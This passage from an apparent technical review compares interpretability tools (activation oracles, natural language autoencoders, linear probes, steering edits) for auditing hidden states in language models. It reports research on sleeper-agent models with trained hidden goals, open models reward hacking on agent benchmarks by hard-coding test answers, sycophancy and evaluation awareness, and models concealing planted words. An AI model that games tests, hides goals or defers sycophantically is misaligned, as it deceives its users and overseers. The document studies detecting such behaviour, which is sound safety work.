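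A confidence measure should rank correct answers above incorrect ones, which AUROC measures, and it should also be calibrated. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The ranges below cover the four oracles:

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
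| Probability of the word "very high" as the oracle's confidence | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence number that an oracle writes is useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100 on almost every sample. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote 100 percent for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while confidence measured by agreement among samples was 75 percent for the correct answer and 10 percent for the incorrect one.

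Scoring the candidate words directly gave the best ranking on every oracle and many more correct answers. When the oracles wrote freely, nearly all their wrong answers named none of the 20 candidate words. They wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In a third to a half of those cases, the correct word still had the highest probability of the 20. A behavioral test that grades only the written answer can therefore miss information that the oracle has extracted from the activations.

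An auditor looking for an unknown state won't have a list of 20 candidates. For that situation, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among samples, or the probability of the written answer, to decide which answers to check by hand first. But agreement measures only how consistent an oracle is. If the oracle that kept predicting "the number 10" did so in all 20 samples, it would have 100 percent agreement on a wrong answer.

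These calibration results also come from planted words. For a natural state, researchers could compare an oracle's confidence with the model's later behavior, but this would show how often confident answers match the behavior, not how often they are true. Both false passes and false failures would affect the measured rate.

### Errors and controls

Researchers can look for each of these errors with a specific control:

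| Error | Control that can expose it |
|---|---|
| **False passes** | |
| The verbalizer answers from nearby words | Keep the verbalized tokens and change the earlier text, with a misleading keyword close to them |
| The verbalizer answers from its own knowledge | Run it without activations, and use questions that it and the target model answer differently |
| The verbalization would fit many similar texts | Swap in the verbalization of a closely related text with a different answer |
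| **False failures** | |
| The model changed course | Force an answer at the verbalized token and after each later step |
| The state didn't affect the measured behavior | Choose a request for which the state should matter |
| One run was unrepresentative | Resample many times in the setup that produced the activations |
| The forced answer was unnatural | Vary the wording, allow an undecided answer and compare with the uninterrupted reply |
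| The activation came from the wrong layer or token | Try several of each, and choose among them on separate examples |

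## How does agreement with a trained probe compare?

Researchers can use a trained probe to check a verbalization without waiting for the model to act. If a verbalizer reports that the model represents a user as a child, and a probe for child users gives the same result on the same activation, the report becomes more credible. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on where the probe's training labels came from. If the labels are based on the model's later behavior, errors in the behavioral check carry over to the probe. Labels based on prompts or instructions avoid those errors, but the probe may then detect something else, such as the prompt's topic.

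### Training a probe and using it as a second reading

To train a linear probe, researchers collect activations from one layer, label each one "yes" or "no", and fit a weight for every number in the activation. For an activation h, the probe's estimate is:

P(yes given h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the result of multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the products, and c is a constant. In a simpler method, called difference in means, researchers subtract the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation and score new activations by how far they lie in that direction.

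Researchers then have to test the probe on examples it was not trained on. Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy probe scored an AUROC of 0.77 on its own training data. A probe with thousands of weights can often separate a few dozen examples perfectly even when the labels are random, so this score is very weak evidence that the probe would detect sycophancy in a new conversation.

A probe is most useful as a second reading when its errors are independent of the verbalizer's. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model does or doesn't represent the user as a child. The verbalizer reports this representation in 80 percent of cases where it is present and 20 percent where it is absent, so its report raises the reader's confidence to 80 percent. If a probe with the same error rates but independent errors agrees, confidence rises to 94 percent. If both tools respond to the word "homework"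 and make exactly the same errors, confidence stays at 80 percent.

### Labels from behavior and labels from prompts

In the earlier example of a model that uses simple words with children, the behavior matches the state 80 percent of the time. Researchers could train a probe by labeling an activation "child" whenever the reply is simple. If the mismatches are random, they partly cancel out over many examples, and the probe can end up more accurate than its labels. But if the model also uses simple words with adults who are learning English, the activations probably also contain the fact that the user is learning English. The probe then learns to predict simple replies, and its agreement with the model's behavior shows only that the training worked.

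Labels from prompts avoid this problem. Anthropic used them to detect sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to pursue a dangerous hidden goal when a trigger appears. The probe was trained on generic pairs, such as an assistant answering "yes" or "no" when asked if it was doing something dangerous, which contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behavior. The probe predicted when the models would act on the hidden goal with an AUROC above 0.99. Because the labels did not come from that behavior, the behavior was a separate test of the probe. But the result may not carry over to natural states, since training a model to have a hidden goal could make the goal unusually easy to detect.

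A probe trained on prompt labels can also learn a concept related to the intended one. For example, Heidari and colleagues derived an evaluation-awareness direction from pairs of prompts, and it might also respond when a teacher asks for help writing an exam. A verbalization of that conversation that mentions testing would then agree with the probe, even though the model may only be representing the topic of tests.

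### How well probes predict behavior

Ivanova and colleagues compared probes with methods that use only text. The probes were a linear probe, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and a probe on sparse autoencoder features. The text methods were a classifier based on word frequencies and GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning with or without a few labeled examples.

For yes/no tasks, they multiplied the share of "yes" cases that a method identified by the share of "no" cases that it identified. Random guessing scores 0.25 on this measure, and always answering "yes" scores 0. Scores in the table use this measure unless the table names another. They also tested each method on an unfamiliar kind of data without changing the cutoff for a "yes".

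| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Will Qwen3-32B stop reasoning soon? | After training on unfamiliar data, every probe had an AUROC above 0.90. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. |
| Will Gemma-3-27B use a self-deletion command in its next reply, after a user keeps rejecting its answers? | The linear and sparse autoencoder probes scored highest, but GPT-5.2's confidence ratings had similar AUROCs. |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence that the model reports afterwards? | No method exceeded 0.48 on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the probes fell almost to 0. |
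| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | On moral dilemmas, the linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 with examples 0.83. Both fell to about chance on questions about sarcasm. |
| Did a professor's hint sway the answer? | On familiar data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the probes 0.60 to 0.66. On physical-reasoning questions, the attention probe scored 0.67 and GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46. |
| Is this an answer the model rarely gives? | GPT-5.2 beat the probes on familiar data. Most methods barely beat chance on unfamiliar data. |
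| Is this reasoning unusually long or short for the prompt? | GPT-5.2 did better than most probes, but the attention probe did about as well. |
| How undecided is the model partway through? | The attention probe explained 42 percent of the variance on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, every method typically did worse than always predicting the average. |
| Which earlier sentences does the model need to keep? | No method did particularly well. This task did not use trained probes. |

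The trained classifiers had far more examples to learn from than GPT-5.2, with 46,160 for the first task against a handful at most. When GPT-5.2 had to answer yes or no on that task, it predicted in at least 97 percent of cases that the model would stop. The word-frequency classifier, which saw no activations, also clearly beat GPT-5.2. A probe can therefore beat a language model without using any information beyond the text.

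*When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* (2026), an earlier version of this work with five tasks, also found that methods trained for a specific task could do well, but ready-made ones did poorly on unfamiliar data. A later version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), added human reviewers, who often did no better than chance. No single method was best on every task, but a combination of all the methods did better than the human reviewers on six of seven.

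These results should make auditors cautious about using a probe outside the setting it was trained in. On the sycophancy task, AUROCs fell less than the other scores, which suggests that much of the drop in those scores came from a badly placed cutoff. Auditors could partly correct this with labeled examples from the new setting. They could also compare how the probe and the verbalizer rank transcripts, which doesn't require a fixed cutoff for either.

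The sycophancy task also shows how a probe can learn something other than its intended target. The model was generally less certain of its answer in the runs labeled sycophantic, and a baseline that used only this uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. So a sycophancy probe could be detecting uncertainty. A verbalization that describes the model as undecided between two answers may then agree with the probe even though neither has detected deference to the user.

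Some labels on the hint task are probably wrong. A response counts as following the hint if it gives the hinted answer and the hint made that answer much more common across runs. Suppose the hinted answer is B, and the model answers B in 40 of 100 runs without the hint and 75 of 100 with it. All 75 responses would count as following the hint, although the model would probably have answered B in about 40 of them anyway. A probe trained on these labels may learn to recognize questions on which hints tend to work, rather than whether the hint changed a particular answer. This error is smaller in the sycophancy labels because the researchers required the model to give the suggested answer in less than 15 percent of runs without the user's opinion.

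Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles on the same group of tasks. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. Noisy labels may have limited the oracles' performance, or a linear probe may already extract most of the useful information. In either case, an oracle trained this way learns to predict the same labels as the probe, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the labels describe the model's state. Oracles are mainly useful for questions without labels, because a probe takes less compute when labels already exist.

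### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by finding the answer key. Here, it counts as a natural state if nobody deliberately trained the model to do it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs by the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks.

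The researchers found a direction associated with reward hacking by taking the difference in means on simple synthetic code examples. They then built probes that detected reward hacking in the models' real runs, including cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. Success on real runs is better evidence than success on more synthetic code would have been, because the real runs were unlike the probes' training examples.

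The title's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking is harder to establish. Goodfire interpreted the direction by looking for internet text that strongly activated it. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. The direction seems to represent the general idea of gaming a measure, so it might also be active when a model reads about cheating, repairs a test that is easy to game, or considers a shortcut and rejects it.

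The behavioral label is also broad. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognizing an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions from memory. A verbalization that mentions a hidden test could match such a label even if the model went on to solve the problem properly.

### Agreement by chance

When a behavior is this common, detectors can agree often even if they are poor at telling which runs involve it. Where 96 percent of runs involve reward hacking, a detector that flags every run is right 96 percent of the time.

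The same problem affects comparisons between a verbalizer and a probe. Suppose each flags 90 percent of transcripts. If their results were unrelated, both would flag a transcript 81 percent of the time and neither would flag it 1 percent of the time, so they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

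If the two tools agree on 86 percent of transcripts, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.22. In a set of 100 transcripts, both tools would flag 83. Each would leave 10 unflagged, but only 3 transcripts would be unflagged by both. With so few transcripts, even unrelated detectors with these rates would agree at least this often about 6 percent of the time.

A high kappa rules out the possibility that two tools agree only because both often return "yes". But two tools could still have a kappa of 1 if both only checked whether a transcript contains the word "cheat".

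### When the oracle leaves out what a probe can find

Probes can also reveal what a verbalizer omits. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. Surprisingly, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf".

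The effect was clearest when the target models had trained only on the word game and had learned to give helpful hints. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word in 94 percent of cases. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it in 71 percent, and those trained on a model hiding the same word in only 35 percent. The failure was specific to the word, even when one target model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse.

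Bersia and Gaintseva then trained probes on the oracles' own activations and found that the leaf-trained oracle still contained information that did not reach its answers. When it read activations from models giving hints, a probe near its last layer was 93 percent accurate at identifying which of the five words was hidden. Yet when the hidden word was "leaf", that word typically ranked 8,788th among possible outputs at the same layer, compared with third for the original oracle.

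To locate the problem, the researchers removed the fine-tuning changes from a few layers of the oracle at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the hidden word most strongly and consistently. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present throughout training, whatever the question. If so, training an oracle on the model under audit could make it miss traits that are always present in that model.

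The probes identified the hidden word, or its absence, from the target models' activations with at least 98 percent accuracy, even when a model was working out 15 × 27. But activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have recognized the copy instead of its hidden word. This is less likely because probes also transferred between different fine-tuning methods, though copies hiding the same word shared some of their training conversations. Even if a probe did detect "moon" during a multiplication, the word had no apparent role in the calculation.

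The experiments used only planted words and a single base model, but they show that an oracle's failure to report information doesn't prove the information is absent.

### Agreement with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder provides another way to read the activation. It is trained without labels from behavior, and researchers work out what each feature represents only after training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such features supported the claims in NLA verbalizations and found generally strong agreement. They add that agreement is hard to measure precisely because the claims are often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would support a verbalization's general theme but not its claim that the text mentions a particular king.

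The two methods are also not fully independent. Both learn to reconstruct activations, so both favor information that accounts for a large part of an activation and could miss a small detail that determines the model's answer.

The sparse autoencoder and the NLA gave different results on the model, described earlier, that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system. In audits, the sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that these habits exploited known flaws. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned that idea. The idea was correct, so the lack of a matching feature would have been a poor reason to reject it. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model and inherited its knowledge of the flaws, so some of the NLA's success may have come from that knowledge instead of the activations.

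Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are probably less able than an NLA to invent information, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they may miss information the model stores nonlinearly. An NLA might detect such information, but it may be unable to put some states into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

### When verbalizer, probe and behavior disagree

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass a set of tests, and an auditor wants to know whether the model represents its own solution as cheating. The behavior to check is whether the code hard-codes the test answers instead of calculating them.

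| Verbalization mentions cheating | Probe detects cheating | Answers are hard-coded | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model probably represents the solution as cheating, unless both tools are reacting to the code itself. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model may have considered cheating and rejected it, or only read about it. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The verbalizer may have recovered the code and judged it, or the probe may not work on this kind of task. |
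| No | Yes | Yes | The verbalizer may have a blind spot, or the probe may respond to hard-coded answers whatever the model represents. |
| Yes | No | No | The verbalizer may have invented the claim, though the probe could also have missed a state that the model did not act on. |
| No | Yes | No | The probe may be detecting a related topic, such as test design, or the verbalizer may have missed a rejected shortcut. |
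| No | No | Yes | The model may have misunderstood the task and thought that a table of answers was acceptable, or both tools may have read the wrong token. |
| No | No | No | There is little sign of cheating, but both tools could have missed a plan that the model abandoned. |

A majority vote would settle these cases poorly, because two of the three results may share a cause. When the verbalizer and the probe both detect cheating but the answers are not hard-coded, the behavioral check alone would count the verbalization as wrong. The auditor could instead look for an earlier draft in which the model started to hard-code the answers. If there is none, they could remove any discussion of cheating from the prompt and see whether both tools still detect it.

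### Choosing between a probe and a behavioral check

A linear probe on Qwen3-8B needs only about 4,000 multiplications per activation, because the target model has already computed the activations. An NLA writes roughly 500 tokens per activation, which takes about a billion times as much computation with a verbalizer the size of Qwen3-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to verbalize every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, while probes could be run on all of them. Checking behavior by resampling can also take a lot of computation, because labeling a single point may require dozens of continuations.

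Most of the work in building a probe is obtaining good labels. To predict when reasoning would stop, Ivanova and colleagues labeled each example in their large training set by where a single recorded chain of thought had ended, which took less compute than resampling. Researchers can often do this if the training labels only need to be roughly right, as long as they use better labels for testing.

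A probe can test only for the property in its labels, while behavior can test any claim that predicts a distinct outcome. Researchers can get new explanations more readily from a verbalizer than from either of these. In the language-switching case, the verbalizations suggested that the model represented the user as Russian. Researchers could then have trained a probe on users whose first language they knew and tested it on new conversations.

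Later behavior is usually a more independent check than a probe. A probe reads the same kind of activation as the verbalizer, so both can pick up the same nearby words or miss information held at another layer. The target model produces its behavior without using either tool, although behavior and verbalization can still share a cause because the same prompt affects both. Probes are more useful when the model conceals a state or does not act on it. They can also reveal a state earlier. Boppana and colleagues, for example, used probes to predict answers well before the written reasoning reached them.

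A probe also gives less evidence that the model uses the information. In the earlier tomato soup example, a probe might clearly detect the user's peanut allergy, but only rerunning the request without the allergy would show that it made no difference to the recipe.

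## What do interventions and reconstruction scores add?

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in a verbalization by changing that information inside the model and checking whether its behavior changes as expected. A correct prediction or a probe that agrees with the verbalization doesn't show this. With an NLA, researchers can make the change by editing the words of the verbalization. The advantage of reconstruction scores is that researchers can calculate one for any activation, even if the model never acts on it. But a high score mainly shows that the verbalization picks out the right activation, which it can do even if it contains false claims.

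### Steering with an edited verbalization

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with the verbalization of an activation h at one token. They rewrite the part they want to test, and the reconstructor turns the original and the edited text into two activations. Subtracting the first from the second gives a difference vector, Δ. They then rerun the model with the activation at that token changed to:

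h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h. Adding the difference to h, instead of replacing h with the edited reconstruction, keeps everything in h that the verbalization left out.

The formula also scales Δ to a fixed length, so an edit that hardly changes the reconstruction can still cause a large change in the activation. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, changing one token of a description rotated the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average. The difference between the original and edited reconstructions is then about 3 percent of the length of either one, and steering at α = 0.5 would lengthen it about 18-fold. A successful edit therefore shows that the model responds to a direction, but not how strongly that direction was present in the original activation.

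### From rabbit to mouse

In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbalization at the line break mentions rabbits repeatedly, which suggests that the model has planned its rhyme before starting the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the verbalization, then steered the model only at the line break.

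At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50 percent. Fewer than 80 percent of completions ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The loss of "rabbit" is weak evidence on its own, since a strong push in any direction might disrupt a plan. The appearance of "mouse" is better evidence, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce it. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

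The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the original length. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning, it consistently produced "mouse". The edit may have failed on Opus because the NLA reads the wrong layer, the plan is spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction is too inaccurate. A failed edit is therefore not strong evidence that the verbalization was false.

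### From reward to penalty

The second test uses the earlier toy case, in which a user asks for an odd number but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. The researchers chose the ">" that closes the formula's tag, where the verbalizations mentioned the reward most clearly. In five verbalizations, they changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized", and they averaged the difference vectors. They repeated this ten times with new verbalizations. Steering with the averaged vector at that token alone increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

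This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the output does not appear in the edit. A vector that only promoted the new words would make the model more likely to write about penalties. To produce an odd number instead, the model has to combine the changed information with the rest of the prompt. Separately, the model gave even numbers more often when the researchers increased the reward in the prompt, which suggests that the reward affects its answer.

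The random vector doesn't rule out every other explanation, however. The user had asked for an odd number, so a vector that made the model follow instructions more carefully in general would have had the same effect. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by rewarding odd numbers while the user also asks for an odd number. The model should then move towards even numbers if the edit reverses the meaning of the reward, but keep giving odd numbers if the edit only makes it follow instructions more carefully.

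*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation of the original result, which seems right. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one output. The distinction matters little to an auditor who only wants to know whether reward information influenced the answer, but more to one who wants to know what the model believes.

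The result is also hard to generalize from because, as described earlier, it is sensitive to prompts and apparently did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

### Edits can work when the verbalization is partly wrong

An edit tests only the part of the verbalization that researchers change. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used edits to make Qwen3-1.7B check its work less often. Vitenko started with 35 places in one chain of thought where the next paragraph opened with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of each verbalization, which predicted the coming text, with a standard prediction that the model would continue the solution. Vitenko then averaged the 35 difference vectors and added the result at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems.

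On 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the model wrote 45.8 percent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the fixed direction did not separate necessary checks from needless ones.

The edits worked even though the verbalizations were not very accurate. One correctly indicated that the model had found a contradiction, but quoted a sentence that appears nowhere in the model's reasoning. The NLA's FVE was 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on reasoning.

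Vitenko also points out that the experiment doesn't show the verbalizations were needed. Researchers could write two texts by hand, one predicting doubt and one predicting another step, and steer with the difference between their reconstructions. If that worked equally well, the edit's success would be evidence about the reconstructor, not about what the verbalizer had read from the activation. The same control would be useful in the rhyme and reward cases.

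The effect of an edit doesn't always follow from its meaning either. Steering in the opposite direction made Qwen3-1.7B write more paragraphs of doubt, as expected. Vitenko also edited the verbalizations to predict "Wait" and built a direction from those edits, but steering with that direction did not add doubt.

### Does better reconstruction mean a more useful verbalization?

Interventions require new runs of the model for each claim, while a reconstruction score takes one pass through the reconstructor. If the score tracked how informative a verbalization was, researchers could often use it instead of a behavioral check.

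The first evidence was encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tracked their scores during training on five evaluations with known answers, including text classification and the black-square test described earlier. Scores on all five improved as FVE rose, although some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 percent on classification.

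The pattern did not hold between models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. FVE is therefore a poor basis for comparing NLAs built for different models. The result doesn't show that worse reconstruction helps, because the target models differ in other ways.

Longer training also separated the two. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracks NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 training iterations, averaged over 12 runs. Every evaluation improved dramatically in the first 100 iterations. Reconstruction continued to improve after that, but the evaluations went in different directions:

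| After the first 100 iterations | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Improved for most of training | Naming a Taboo word, mentioning an injected concept |
| Stayed about the same | Influence of a hint, age of a blog's author |
| Declined | Plausible maths technique, historical period of a text |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that NLAs may still be learning to report the information in the first row. They suspect that the activations contain little of the information in the second row, and that the information in the third row improves reconstruction only slightly.

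A verbalization can improve reconstruction by copying the source text instead of describing the model's state. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. They then trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no verbalization. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so a score of 0.64 may not require any description of what the model is doing. Researchers who report an FVE should include a baseline like this, just as behavioral tests need a text-only baseline.

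A better reconstruction score can also come with worse writing and more false claims. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both quantities changed during training, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction caused the problems. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

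### True information that doesn't improve the score

Some accurate information can't improve reconstruction even if the reconstructor is perfect. Lek and colleagues show this for activations scaled to length 1, as in NLA training. If μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit a verbalization z, the lowest possible expected loss is:

minimum loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The loss depends only on the length of that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four directions is zero, so the minimum loss is 2. A verbalization that narrows the possibilities to east or west rules out half of them, but those two directions also average to zero, so the minimum loss is still 2. Similarly, if strong approval and strong disapproval were opposite directions, reporting that the model had a strong opinion might not lower an NLA's loss unless the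 report also said whether the opinion was approval or disapproval.

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the verbalization. For example, if the noisy copy points roughly northeast, knowing that the original points either east or west helps recover it. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the improvement in usefulness, limited the growth in unsupported claims and produced fewer writing defects. It still rewards a verbalization for helping to recover the activation, so it can reward false wording.

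### The right activation with the wrong claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* separates two abilities that a reconstruction score combines. Identification means matching a description to the right activation. Discrimination means telling a true description of that activation from a false one. The experiment uses 40 conversations and a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for a Qwen model. The reconstructor turns each candidate description into an activation, and the experiment selects the candidate whose activation is closest in direction to the real one.

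The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies of itself in which one claim had been changed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 47 to 73 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected by chance. The original won between 56 and 64 percent of the time whether one, two or four claims were changed.

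In one case the rival differed from the original only in saying "copyright" instead of "trademark". Such false edits increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The altered descriptions also identified their activation among the 40 as often as the originals did, about 95 percent of the time.

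The original won slightly more often against the false rivals than against rivals made by mechanical word swaps that didn't deliberately change a claim, which is a weak signal of truth. Against the word-swap rivals, it won 48 to 51 percent of the time.

The experiment depends on the NLA's original description being true, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of the claims from a released NLA for the same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. If a claim was already false, there was no reason for it to score better than another false claim. Suppose that only a quarter of the changed claims had been true, and that the rest scored better than their replacements half the time. The overall rate of 60.2 percent would then mean that the true claims scored better than their replacements about 91 percent of the time. The result may therefore reflect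 inaccurate descriptions as well as an insensitive reconstructor. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, so it doesn't show how well the score would separate true and false claims about the model's plans.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this weakness comes from the test itself. Suppose a verbalization links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to reproduce the activation. If so, deleting the second part or replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. An intervention could distinguish these explanations, because if the state makes the model soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model's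 replies blunter.

This example is an extreme case, because explanatory words can also change the reconstruction, as "penalty" did. The paper acknowledges this but argues that such words, true or false, improve the score only by moving the reconstruction closer to the activation.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits that reply. They deleted individual claims about the source text from verbalizations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, so the score is somewhat related to truth. But deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one, which suggests that a false claim can help if it is close to the right topic. The trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

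These criticisms don't refute the original NLA paper, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed that good reconstruction guarantees a faithful explanation. They say their training does not explicitly encourage faithfulness, and they checked their case studies with other methods, including attribution graphs, steering and searches of the training data. They recommend NLAs as a source of hypotheses. Both *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* and Dingeto acknowledge this, but Dingeto objects that the reconstruction score is the number reported for these NLAs and the main criterion their users apply.

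### The reconstructor's sensitivity and the model's

Dingeto mainly argues that a claim can matter for the reconstruction without mattering for the target model's behavior, or vice versa. Changing a claim in a verbalization and measuring the new reconstruction tests only the reconstructor. To test the target model, researchers would have to change the corresponding information in its activations or prompt and observe what it does.

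In Dingeto's audit of a released NLA, described earlier, the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 percent of specific claims. The verbalizations still had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing them preserved 89 percent of that score, while masking their content words preserved only 4 percent. The score seems to depend on the general subject and little on most individual details.

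A reconstruction can also depend heavily on a false claim. Dingeto trained small NLAs on invented stories in which every fact was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalization placed her at a market with a mirror. Changing either false word made the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned to use these words as a private code. Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor can expose such codes. In Dingeto's experiments, the swap reduced the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent.

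Larger NLAs show little sign of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing verbalizations or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the typical rewrite by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as substituting a description of another conversation did.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read, then checks the verbalizer's claims with a new probe. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the verbalizer's stated words were true 44 percent of the time with this training and 6 percent without it. The probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the training.

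Dingeto also tested the method against an adversary that replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. Choosing words this way removed about 87 percent of the penalty that a random false word would have caused. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

RECAP requires developers to choose the facts in advance and train the target model to keep them readable. When Dingeto continued training without that objective, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. RECAP also checks only what an activation contains. Changing the activation barely affected Pythia's behavior, so the model may have stored the facts without using them. An auditor who wants to know whether a fact influenced an answer would still need an intervention.

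*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes combining the two tests. Researchers would edit one explanatory claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and compare its behavior with what the claim predicts. This would save many runs of the target model. But Dingeto's results suggest that the first step would set aside nearly every specific claim, including some true ones, because the reconstruction is not a very sensitive test. So when an edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, researchers should test the claim another way, such as by editing the prompt, before rejecting it.
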